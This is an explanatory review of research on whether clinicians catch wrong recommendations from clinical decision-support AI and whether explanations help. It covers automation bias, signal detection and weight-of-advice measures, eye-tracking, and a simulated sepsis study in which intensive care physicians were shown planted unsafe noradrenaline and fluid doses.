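# How clinicians detect wrong AI recommendations, and whether explanations help

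## What counts as a wrong recommendation, an explanation and a detected error

Clinical decision-support systems are computer programs that use a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment, while a clinician makes the final decision. For example, an intensive care physician might be treating a patient with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The patient has infected, leaking heart valves and blood pressure that is already high. The physician chooses a low dose (0.05 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute) of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. The system then recommends 0.70, which would put the patient at risk of bleeding, a stroke or organ failure. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) presented physicians with a simulated patient much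 like this one, though the two doses here are illustrative.

The hospital relies on the physician to catch a wrong AI recommendation. It is hard to tell whether the physician has caught the error, because they might reject the recommendation after a careful look at the chart or out of a habit of ignoring software.

### Recommendations and how they go wrong

A recommendation is the action or diagnosis that the system proposes, not any reason displayed with it. In the sepsis case, it is a dose. For example, the AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, learned from past intensive care records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs such as noradrenaline). *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that patients in septic shock need vasopressors when fluids alone cannot maintain their blood pressure, and that clinicians still dispute the right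 balance of the two.

Other systems produce a diagnosis (an ECG machine prints "atrial fibrillation", an irregular heart rhythm), a risk score (a 3% chance that a mole is malignant) or a marked region on a scan. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce free text, which can mix sound and unsound advice in one paragraph. Scores and marked regions only imply a recommendation. A clinician will probably take 3% to mean that the mole can be left alone, and an unmarked scan to mean that there is nothing to find.

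Some wrong recommendations, such as noradrenaline at 7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, would look implausible for almost any patient. These errors are the easiest to notice because clinicians can recognise them from general knowledge of the drug alone.

A recommendation of 0.70 is plausible but wrong for this patient. Some patients in deep shock do get doses that high, but this patient's blood pressure makes the dose hazardous. To see the error, the physician has to check the recommended dose against the blood pressure on the monitor. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) sets out safety rules for the AI Clinician and classes a dose above 0.65 as a hazard when blood pressure is high, with exceptions such as a patient with a traumatic brain injury who may need a high pressure. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models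 in infectious disease, gives a subtler example, in which the advice recommends the right antiretroviral drugs but starts them too early in a patient with HIV and a cryptococcal (fungal) infection.

A system can also be wrong by omission, when it should have raised an alert or marked a lesion and did not. The clinician then has no recommendation to check. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than in a control condition without alerts. The comparison shows that people can find some of these errors unaided but miss them when they expect the software to catch them. A false "normal" result works in much the same way. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automated advice reportedly sways clinicians most when the system calls a case normal.

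Researchers choose which kind of error to plant, and that choice strongly affects the detection rate they find. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, used deliberately extreme doses and acknowledge that their results may not apply to borderline ones. Festor and colleagues likewise warn that using extreme doses may overestimate how often physicians stop bad advice. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, instead made the wrong recommendations plausible on purpose when they asked clinically trained participants whether chest radiographs showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Because extreme errors should be easier to notice than plausible ones, a high detection rate in the first design would be consistent with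 a low rate in the second.

Researchers also have to decide what "wrong" means. Han and colleagues took the label in a public image dataset as the truth, though they say it is not an independent clinical diagnosis. For sepsis there is no agreed correct dose, so researchers rely on expert judgement and call a recommendation unsafe if a panel, or the researchers themselves, think it would probably harm the patient. Such judgements can be contentious. For example, the 2022 safety rules counted it as a hazard to give no vasopressor and almost no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Human clinicians had done this at 15,630 of the 29,089 points in the records where it was possible, or 54%. Either clinicians often leave dangerously low pressure untreated, or the rule also classes some reasonable decisions as hazards. Festor and Jia's team suspected that clinicians were tolerating low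 pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without seeking or weighing contrary information. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides its effects into errors of commission (following incorrect advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt appeared). Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but automation bias describes how someone decides, while over-reliance describes the result. A physician who reads the whole chart, thinks hard and still follows a wrong recommendation shows over-reliance without automation bias. A physician who accepts a correct dose without looking at the patient shows automation bias, but error counts miss it because the dose was right.

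### What an explanation can contain

An explanation is information about why the system made a recommendation, shown alongside it. The information clinicians get varies a good deal by format.

| Explanation | What the clinician might see |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | "Main inputs, in order: blood pressure, lactate, urine output, heart rate, age" |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier patients, with their doses and whether they survived |
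| Predicted outcome | "Predicted risk of death at this dose: 18%, down from 22%" |
| Heatmap | Colour over the part of a scan that most affected the output |
| Written reasoning | "Lactate is rising, which suggests poor circulation, so increase noradrenaline" |
| Pointer to evidence | "Look at the lower corner of the left lung: is the sharp angle blunted?" |

Nagendran and colleagues displayed four explanations at once: the five most important inputs, the three training cases that most influenced what the system had learned, the predicted change in short-term mortality, and a sentence on how much better the system rated its recommended dose than the alternatives. All four concern the model. A physician who sees blood pressure at the top of the input list learns that it mattered to the calculation, but not whether the pressure is high or whether a high pressure is a reason against the dose.

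A verifiable explanation points the user to evidence they can use to check the recommendation. In the version that Han and colleagues built, participants could click "View evidence" to open a card that named a region of the radiograph and the features to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card gave no diagnosis, confidence score or heatmap. Outside an experiment, verifiable explanations are harder to separate from other kinds. Written reasoning that quotes a lactate value gives the reader something to look up, and a heatmap at least shows them where to look. An explanation counts as verifiable if the clinician could find, by following it, that the recommendation is wrong.

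### Noticing, checking, rejecting and escalating

Error detection means recognising that a recommendation is wrong. It happens in the clinician's head, so researchers have to infer it from what they can record.

Checking is comparing the recommendation with the patient's data, the image or another source before deciding. Rejection is not following the recommendation, whether or not it was wrong. Escalation is asking a senior colleague or a second clinician before deciding. Any of these can occur without the others. The physician in the sepsis case might see from the number alone that 0.70 is far too high and reject it without checking anything. Or the physician might check the monitor, feel uneasy without being able to say what is wrong, and call a consultant. A clinician can also notice a problem but comply anyway because they doubt their own judgement.

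Festor and colleagues asked about disagreement and danger separately, because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous. Physicians rated their agreement with the recommendation on a five-point scale, then said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. They also said whether they wanted senior help. Physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations outright, and the detection rate rises to 92% if requests for a senior opinion also count.

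Han and colleagues defined four outcomes by whether participants adopted or rejected the recommendation and whether they checked it first. Zooming in on the image or opening the evidence card counted as checking. Only the group with explanations had a card to open, which gave that group one more way to be counted as checking. The authors therefore treat the comparison as exploratory.

### Why the rejection rate cannot measure detection

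Most experiments report the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians rejected. On its own, this share is a poor measure of error detection, because a clinician who rejects every recommendation scores 100% without detecting any errors.

Signal detection theory deals with this problem. Psychologists first used it for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a framework for studying how people detect errors in AI outputs. In this framework, every recommendation gives the clinician some impression that it is wrong. The impression is stronger on average for wrong recommendations than for right ones, but the two ranges overlap. The clinician rejects a recommendation when the impression passes a personal threshold, called the criterion. The rejection rate therefore depends on two separate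 factors, how far apart the two ranges are and where the clinician has set the threshold.

Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that the clinician rejects (the hit rate) and F the share of right recommendations that the clinician rejects (the false-alarm rate). Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

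The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average impression from wrong recommendations and the average impression from right ones. It is 0 for someone who cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The criterion c is 0 for someone with no leaning, negative for someone inclined to reject recommendations and positive for someone inclined to accept them.

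In an invented example, Reader A rejects 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones, which gives d′ = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and c = 0. Reader B rejects 90% of wrong ones and 40% of right ones, which gives d′ = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and c = −0.51. Reader B catches more errors because B rejects more recommendations of both kinds (lower c), but B is worse at telling wrong from right (lower d′).

B may still be the better safeguard. Suppose the system is right 90 times in 100. Reader A then stops 8 of the 10 errors and rejects 18 of the 90 good recommendations, while B stops 9 errors and rejects 36 good recommendations. Whether catching one more error justifies rejecting 18 more good recommendations depends on what the error would have done to the patient. Radiologists have used this trade-off deliberately. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists were told to read all images with a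 low threshold first, then reread the positive ones with a high threshold, after a 1949 address to the Radiological Society of North America drew attention to radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently.

The formula for d′ assumes that both ranges of impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread, which matters when two values are as close as 1.68 and 1.53. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect, and a study that records only "followed" or "rejected" cannot test it. Wrong recommendations range from absurd to subtle, so their spread may well be wider. If it were about a third wider, readers A and B would have the same sensitivity and differ only in where they set the threshold. Researchers can estimate the spread by collecting graded answers ("how sure are you that this is wrong?"), because each grade acts as a separate threshold.

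The other difficulty is the small number of trials. The intensive care physicians each saw two unsafe recommendations, so an individual's hit rate could only be 0, 50 or 100%, and z is infinite at 0 and at 100%. The common correction replaces a rate of 100% with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. With two trials, a perfect score becomes 75%, which reflects the correction more than the physician's performance. Researchers can pool data across people instead, but that is safe only if those people have similar sensitivity and thresholds, and juniors and consultants may not.

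An AI aid can shift how much evidence people require without significantly changing their accuracy, as an experiment outside medicine shows. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 lay participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some unaided and some with an AI aid that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare the theme present than those without AI. Their criterion, c, was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower when an explanation came with it. Participants who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group. The criterion here concerned the puzzle itself rather than the AI's advice, and word puzzles are very different from clinical work.

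### How far advice moves a dose

Doses are not accepted or rejected so much as adjusted. A physician who meant to give 100 ml of fluid per hour, sees a recommendation of 500 and orders 200 has neither followed the advice nor ignored it. The influence of advice, which the psychology literature calls the weight of advice, puts a number on this:

influence = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

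In the example, the value is (200 − 100) / (500 − 100) = 0.25, so the physician moved a quarter of the way to the advice. A value of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the physician adopted it. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies of advice-taking typically report a mean of about 0.3. The value is negative when someone moves away from the advice, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, interprets as a sign of distrust. Some researchers take absolute values in the formula, which makes a move away from the advice look the same as a move towards it.

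The formula becomes unstable when the advice and the initial dose nearly agree, because the denominator is then close to zero, and a few such cases can distort an average. Suppose the physician starts at 100, the system recommends 104 and the final order is 110. The influence is 10/4, or 2.5, even though the change is of no clinical interest. If the physician had instead gone down to 96, the influence would be −1. If the recommendation is exactly 100, the ratio is undefined.

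Researchers have several ways to repair the measure, but each has drawbacks. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* dropped cases where the first estimate equalled the advice, along with values above 2 or below −1. For one of its summaries, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) kept only cases where the gap between the first estimate and the advice was at least 5 units. It also cut the ratios off at 0 and 1, which hides any movement away from the advice. Its main estimate fitted a single weight to all the cases together. This method weights each case by the square of the gap, so a gap of 400 ml/h counts 10,000 times as much as a gap of 4 ml/h. As a result, near-agreements have little effect on the estimate, and the most extreme recommendations dominate it.

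Averages can mislead even when every ratio is well behaved. If one physician in four adopts the 500 ml/h recommendation outright and the other three ignore it, the mean influence is 0.25, the same as if all four had ordered 200 ml/h, but the outcomes for patients are very different. Reporting the difference between the final dose and the recommendation, as Nagendran and colleagues did, also helps, since a small influence from a wildly excessive recommendation can still change the dose dangerously.

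### What eye-tracking records

Doses and rejections show only how a decision ends. To study some of what happens earlier, researchers have clinicians wear glasses that film the scene and track their pupils, then divide the scene into areas of interest. In the sepsis simulation, these were the patient's chart, the vital signs monitor, the mannequin and the AI screen, with smaller areas for each explanation.

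A fixation is a brief pause of the eyes on one place, and researchers count the fixations in an area to estimate how much attention it received. Dwell time is the total time the gaze rested there, and a long dwell time on a radiograph suggests sustained inspection. Both measures increase when the whole decision takes longer, so Han and colleagues also divided dwell time by response time to see whether the image took up a larger share of the decision. Physicians will look at a large screen some of the time by chance, so Nagendran and colleagues compared each area's share of gaze with its share of the physician's field of view. A block of text also takes more fixations to read than a bar chart, regardless of how useful it is to the reader.

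Gaze transitions between areas come closest to recording a comparison. Han and colleagues counted each time gaze moved from the AI output to the radiograph or back. Someone who looks back and forth several times is probably comparing the two, though Han and colleagues point out that uncertainty, a hard case or an awkward interface could produce the same pattern. A person can also look at the evidence without noticing what is wrong with it.

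Blink rate is the least direct of the four measures. People tend to blink less when they concentrate. Nagendran and colleagues give 8 to 15 blinks a minute as typical and treat lower rates as a sign of focus. Blink rate's practical advantage over pupil size, another common proxy for mental effort, is that room lighting does not seem to affect it.

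## Why an explanation might, or might not, lead a clinician to check

In the sepsis case, the physician chose a noradrenaline dose of 0.05 and the system recommended 0.70, despite the patient's high blood pressure. The physician could notice the error in four ways:

- The recommendation clashes with a judgement the physician has already formed, here a dose 14 times lower.
- The value lies outside the range the physician usually sees.
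- The reasons displayed with the recommendation contain a flaw.
- The recommendation does not fit the patient's data, such as the pressure on the monitor.

Clinicians need an explanation to notice a flaw in the system's reasons, but they can detect a wrong recommendation in other ways without one. An explanation may also direct a physician to the monitor, but the physician could have looked there anyway. A high rejection rate therefore does not show that explanations helped. In the sepsis simulation, Nagendran and colleagues asked physicians for a dose before showing them the recommendation, so every physician had a number to compare with it. A clinician who opens a record and finds the recommendation already on the screen may have no such number. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, cite several studies in which seeing explanations before deciding for themselves anchored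 people to the system's answer.

### From unsafe recommendation to rejection

Nagendran and colleagues describe how explanations are supposed to protect patients. A physician sees an unsafe recommendation and then its explanation, notices a deficiency in the explanation or finds nothing in it that would justify the dose, and so rejects the recommendation. This process can fail at any step, and each failure would leave different evidence.

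| Link | How it could fail | What researchers would observe |
|---|---|---|
| From seeing the explanation on screen to reading it | The physician goes straight from the dose to the order | Gaze rarely reaches the explanation |
| From reading it to seeing a flaw | The flaw is subtle, or there is none to see | Physicians object to flawed reasons no more often than to sound ones |
| From seeing a flaw to rejecting the recommendation | The physician has doubts but defers to the system | Physicians who can name the flaw follow the recommendation as often as those who missed it |

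Even if every link holds, the explanation might add nothing, because physicians might have rejected the same recommendations without it. Ruling this out requires a comparison group that sees the recommendations without explanations.

The sepsis simulation was a limited test of whether physicians can see a flaw in an explanation, because each patient's explanation was identical whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. Physicians could still judge that it poorly justified an extreme dose, but the researchers had not put a specific flaw in it. That may be one reason physicians gave the explanations no appreciably greater attention when the dose was unsafe.

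Nagendran and colleagues suspect that seeing a flaw may not lead people to reject the recommendation. They cite an experiment in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, whatever the explanation's quality. But participants may not have evaluated the content at all, in which case they would have had no flaw to act on. A clearer explanation might help a physician who overlooks a flaw, but it would do little for one who sees the flaw and complies anyway. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, someone who finds a task difficult may give in to automation even when they could judge better alone.

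### What an explanation can expose

The case for explanations is strongest when they reveal the system's mistake. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan and highlights an artefact outside the lung. Or suppose someone has typed a blood pressure of 48 into the record instead of 148. A bare recommendation for more noradrenaline would hide the error, but an explanation that includes "blood pressure 48" would let the physician catch it by glancing at the monitor. A clinician might also decide not to trust an output because its explanation gives little weight to laboratory results that the clinician finds worrying, as Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) describe in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

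Fok and Weld doubt that this happens often, because a system can make a bad decision for a credible reason. In their example, a film review praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. A system wrongly labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted phrases are positive, so the reader finds nothing wrong unless they read the whole review. Similarly, an explanation that lists blood pressure and lactate as the main reasons for a noradrenaline dose would look sensible whether the dose was right or wrong.

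The opposite problem is a correct recommendation with a flawed explanation. A clinician who finds the flaw may reject the recommendation. Even a clinician who realises that the recommendation might still be right has to work out the answer from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

#### Explanations that do not describe the decision

Many explanations are post-hoc, produced by a separate method after the model is trained. They approximate what the model computed and can get it wrong. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* therefore warns against requiring explanations of black-box systems, since that would currently mean using post-hoc methods. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that some mismatch is unavoidable because a model that could be explained with complete accuracy would no longer be a black box. They want qualified experts to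 test and certify systems against real outcomes instead. Certification could lower the error rate, but clinicians would still need a way to recognise the remaining errors.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, are the best-known critics of explanations in medicine. As Cinà and colleagues summarise their view, explanations can help users understand a system in general but not judge an individual case. Users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for the individual patient, so they fall back on intuition. This directly challenges the causal chain, which requires a clinician to find the flaw in a particular explanation.

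Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism applies mostly to images. A highlighted patch of pixels has no meaning of its own. The clinician may recognise a kidney in the patch without knowing whether the system responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. In a health record, by contrast, "glucose" means the same thing to the clinician whatever the model does with it. They argue that if a method picks out glucose and body mass index, that may be enough for a clinician to consider whether the output is sensible.

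This reply is only partly convincing. The clinician knows what glucose is, but still does not know whether the model gave it too much weight, and wrong recommendations often rest on sensible inputs. The objection is also weaker against an explanation that helps the clinician examine the patient. Fok and Weld consider it more important, for a single decision, that an explanation helps someone verify the answer than that it describes the model faithfully. A card that directs the reader to a blunted angle at the base of the lung could be useful even if the model never used that angle. But an unfaithful explanation may also send the reader to one part of the image when the system's mistake came from another.

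*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) also rejects the view that approximation makes these explanations much less valuable.

#### Explanations as a sign of quality

People may also treat the existence of an explanation as evidence that the recommendation is good. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which explanations increased trust, in one case regardless of the explanations' quality. If clinicians react this way, adding an explanation could make them check less, even if a careful reader of the explanation would find the error.

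Cinà and colleagues accept that users have such biases but don't think this justifies abandoning explanations. They point out that researchers misuse p-values, yet nobody concludes that science should give up significance testing. They mainly propose training, which European rules already govern for medical devices. But the analogy doesn't show that training would work here. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that the interventions tested by 2017, including some that focused on checking, had little success.

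### Explanations that make checking easier

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps someone verify the answer. They list 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier research and record whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well with only the recommendation and a confidence score. The 21 cases where the pair did not do better include a study of sepsis treatment.

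The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. The five successes came from trivia, Wikipedia questions, mazes and two sets of multiple-choice questions, which differ from clinical decisions in many other ways. Requiring the person and AI together to beat either one alone is also a stricter test than error detection. An explanation that helped clinicians catch more errors would still count as a failure if the AI was more accurate alone.

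Fok and Weld use a maze to show what verification requires. Suppose a system says that a maze has a way out and draws the route. A person can check whether the route crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. But if the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, drawing the route to one exit no longer helps much, because another might be nearer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

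Recommending a dose implies that it is better than the alternatives. An explanation that covers only the recommended dose leaves the clinician to make that comparison. Outcomes in sepsis are also uncertain, so a patient can die after a good decision or survive a bad one. An explanation can therefore rarely show definitively whether a recommended dose is right.

### When a check is worth the effort

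*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, usually unconsciously, and follow the system when checking doesn't seem worth the effort.

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 60% of errors, and a missed error costs the equivalent of 100 minutes. If a share p of recommendations are wrong, then:

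expected gain from checking = p × 0.6 × 100 = 60p minutes

At an error rate of 5% the gain is 3 minutes, which justifies a 2-minute check. At 2% it is only 1.2 minutes, so the check costs more than it saves. The break-even error rate is 2/60, or about 3.3%. An explanation could change this calculation in several ways:

| Effect of the explanation | Time per check | Errors caught | Break-even error rate |
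|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 min | 60% | 3.3% |
| Directs the clinician to the right evidence | 1 min | 60% | 1.7% |
| Makes errors easier to recognise | 2 min | 90% | 2.2% |
| Takes a minute to read and does not help | 3 min | 60% | 5.0% |

With an error rate of 2%, a check is worthwhile only with the explanation that halves the checking time. A 2-minute check would save an average of 2 minutes even if it caught every error, so it would only break even. When errors are rare, making checks quicker can matter more than making them more thorough.

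Valuing the harm from an error at 100 minutes of a clinician's time is far too low if the error causes a stroke. At 1,000 minutes, the original check would be worth doing at any error rate above 0.33%. But the clinician gives up the time and the patient suffers most of the harm, so a busy clinician may act as though the harm were smaller.

An explanation can also help the clinician choose which cases to check. Suppose the system is wrong 2% of the time, and the explanation looks odd for 30% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones. In 1,000 cases, the clinician would see odd explanations for 6 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 49 of the 980 right ones. A recommendation with an odd explanation has an 11% chance of being wrong (6/55), and checking it saves 6.5 minutes on average. When the explanation looks normal, the chance of an error is about 1.5%, and checking takes more time than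 it saves.

Checking only the odd cases saves a net 250 minutes per 1,000 cases, or 15 seconds per case, so it isn't worthwhile if reading each explanation takes longer than that. It also leaves 14 of the 20 errors unchecked. If explanations look equally convincing for right and wrong recommendations, they cannot help the clinician choose which cases to check. And a clinician who assumes the error rate is 2% just because there is an explanation, when it is really 5%, will stop checking even though checking would still be worthwhile.

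#### Testing the account with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half saw only the recommended exit and half also saw the suggested route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

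The drawn route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares), which people could easily solve themselves, but reduced it in the largest (50 by 50). The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes but did not find one. They suggest that many earlier studies found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, adding up an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient in a meal is about as hard as estimating the total.

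The format mattered too. When the AI gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people over-relied on the AI as much as they did with no explanation. When the route turned blue after going through a wall, over-reliance fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw that version. In another experiment, people over-relied less when the bonus for each correct answer was 50 cents rather than 1 cent.

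These results support the idea that whether people check depends on how much effort it takes and how much they gain from it, but they are weaker evidence about clinicians. The AI was wrong in one case out of five, which gives people much more reason to check than a system that is wrong in one case out of fifty. Every wrong explanation also contained a definite fault that anyone could recognise, whereas a clinical explanation may contain no such fault.

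An explanation can also take the place of checking. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 non-experts to decide whether to rely on an AI's verdict about a factual claim. All of them could open the documents behind the verdict. Participants who also saw a written explanation did so less often, but they turned to the documents when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This fits the example of the odd-looking explanation. In both cases, a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict gives the reader little reason to check.

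#### Verification complexity

Research on automation in other fields also suggests that people over-rely on systems that are hard to check. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and rated how hard it was to verify the automation in each. They found automation bias even when people were doing a single task, typically a diagnostic one in which verification was complex. The prevailing view had been that the bias occurs only when people are doing several things at once. The finding would be a concern for medicine, where a clinician may have to combine the history, the chart and an examination to verify one recommendation. However, few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

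*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which neither more complex prescribing tasks nor interruptions led to more automation bias errors, although the researchers had expected both to do so. One possible reason is that the tasks did not differ enough in how hard they were to check. As with the medium mazes, a modest change in difficulty may have no visible effect.

### Looking without registering

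Making a check easier helps only if people take in what they see, and some clinicians never look. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, studied 120 medical students who prescribed with and without software alerts and could consult drug references. Fewer students opened the relevant references when the software was wrong than when they had no software. Less time spent viewing references was associated with more errors of omission and commission.

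Human-factors researchers also describe cases in which someone looks at information that contradicts the automation and does not register it. Counting opened references would not reveal this failure. A physician who already expects to give 0.70 might glance at the monitor to confirm that the patient has a blood pressure reading, and move on without considering that the reading is high.

A related failure is to notice the contrary information and then dismiss it. Fok and Weld suggest that people may find it easier to explain away a conflict between an explanation and their intuition. The physician might see the high pressure and conclude that the system must have information about the patient that is not in the chart.

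A physician who looks at the monitor and still follows the AI's wrong dose recommendation may not have registered the pressure reading, or may have registered and dismissed it. Eye-tracking alone could not distinguish these cases, but researchers could cover the monitor straight after the decision and ask what the pressure was. A physician who had not registered the reading would probably struggle to answer, while one who had dismissed it could give the number and a reason for ignoring it. A clearer display might help the physician who missed the reading, but the one who dismissed it needs a reason to believe that the system can be wrong.

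## Intensive care simulation: what physicians decided and where they looked

Researchers at Imperial College London watched 38 intensive care physicians treat simulated sepsis patients with a bedside screen showing AI recommendations. A third of the recommendations were unsafe. Festor and colleagues (2025) reported what the physicians decided, and Nagendran and colleagues (2024) reported where 19 of them looked.

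### The simulated ward round

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, without a real AI system, and told the physicians so only afterwards. Beforehand, they described a tool that had performed well on past patient records but nobody had yet tested on current patients. The study's public registration, Imperial College London's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, notes that such a tool could make unsafe recommendations, so the physicians had some reason to be wary.

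For each patient, the physician entered a room containing a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. They could examine the mannequin and question the bedside nurse, played by a researcher who gave standard answers. They then set an hourly rate of intravenous fluid and a dose of noradrenaline, rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's support (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves).

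The screen then displayed the recommended doses and all four explanations. Physicians rated their agreement, set both doses again, and could again ask for help. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses. Each case took 5.4 minutes on average, with no time limit.

Every physician saw six patients, four with safe recommendations and two with unsafe ones. The order varied, but the first recommendation was always safe so that physicians would begin with some trust in the tool. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the 2025 paper, lists the safe and unsafe versions of every case. The table gives fluid in millilitres per hour and noradrenaline in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

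| Patient | Blood pressure | Safe: fluid, noradrenaline | Unsafe: fluid, noradrenaline | Main danger of the unsafe doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Man, 50, pneumonia | 78/42 | 900, 0 | 40, 0 | Almost ends fluid treatment too early |
| 2. Woman, 84, urinary infection | 84/50 | 70, 0.09 | 5, 0.75 | Far more noradrenaline than she needs |
| 3. Woman, 42, COVID-19 and a probable new infection | 90/58 | 50, 0.04 | 100, 0.54 | High dose without deep shock |
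| 4. Man, 63, perforated colon, on noradrenaline at 0.34 | 100/70 | 236, 0.38 | 20, 0 | Stops noradrenaline abruptly |
| 5. Woman, 33, infected heart valves | 103/38 | 30, 0.02 | 278, 0.47 | Strains the heart and puts more fluid in the lungs |
| 6. Man, 29, severe soft-tissue infection, on noradrenaline at 0.14 | 89/53 | 0, 0.19 | 377, 0.02 | Cuts noradrenaline while shock is worsening |

The sepsis case that opened this account is based on Patient 5. Festor and colleagues describe her blood pressure as elevated, but the preprint gives it as 103/38, which is not high. A physician would therefore probably not have detected the overdose from the monitor alone. The physician also had to know from the handover note that an ultrasound scan showed two badly leaking heart valves. Noradrenaline makes the heart pump against more resistance, which makes such valves leak more.

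The labels "safe" and "unsafe" are matters of judgement, so the researchers first gave the cases to doctors from their own critical care research group, who agreed with the labels 93% of the time.

### How many recommendations physicians stopped

Physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of safe ones (about 44 of 152). The statistical test treated all 228 decisions as independent even though each physician made six, but the gap is far too large for this assumption to explain it.

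Some of the 29% may reflect reasonable disagreement rather than good recommendations mistaken for dangerous ones, because each safe recommendation was one of several reasonable plans. For patient 6, the safe recommendation was to give no more fluid to a man in shock with a very high lactate, a sign that his tissues may be short of oxygen. The researchers reasoned that he had already gained 7.5 litres of fluid and would get more in surgery, but a physician who weighed the shock more heavily could reasonably have objected. For patient 1, the safe recommendation included fluid but no noradrenaline, though the researchers accept in their notes that a physician might start both together.

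The abstract of the 2025 paper instead compares 92% with 29%, but only the 92% includes requests for a senior opinion.

After a safe recommendation, physicians asked for help in 36% of cases. Festor and colleagues do not report how often these physicians also stopped the recommendation, so the share who did either could range from 36%, if everyone who stopped it also asked for help, to 65%, if nobody did both. The fair comparison is therefore either 83% with 29% for stopping the recommendation, or 92% with 36% to 65% for stopping it or asking for help.

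### Asking for a senior opinion

Counting a request for help as catching an unsafe dose assumes that a senior colleague is available, arrives before the patient gets the dose and disagrees with it. No senior colleague came into the simulation, so the researchers could not test these assumptions. They thought a senior would most likely have rejected the unsafe doses.

Unsafe recommendations made physicians ask for help more often. Physicians asked in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one. Because requests were already common, a request is weak evidence that a physician had noticed an error.

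Based on the percentages, physicians would have let about 13 unsafe recommendations go ahead, and they asked for help in about seven of those cases (54%). The rate for all unsafe recommendations was similar, at 57%. If physicians usually asked for help because they suspected a dose but didn't want to overrule it, requests should have been more common among those who let the dose through. There is no sign of that, though 13 cases are too few to rule it out.

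Juniors (less than five years in intensive care) asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for seniors. Juniors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations outright and seniors stopped 83%. Including requests for help, the figures were 94% and 91%. Neither of these last two differences was statistically significant. About six unsafe recommendations remained, two that juniors neither stopped nor asked for help with and four that seniors didn't.

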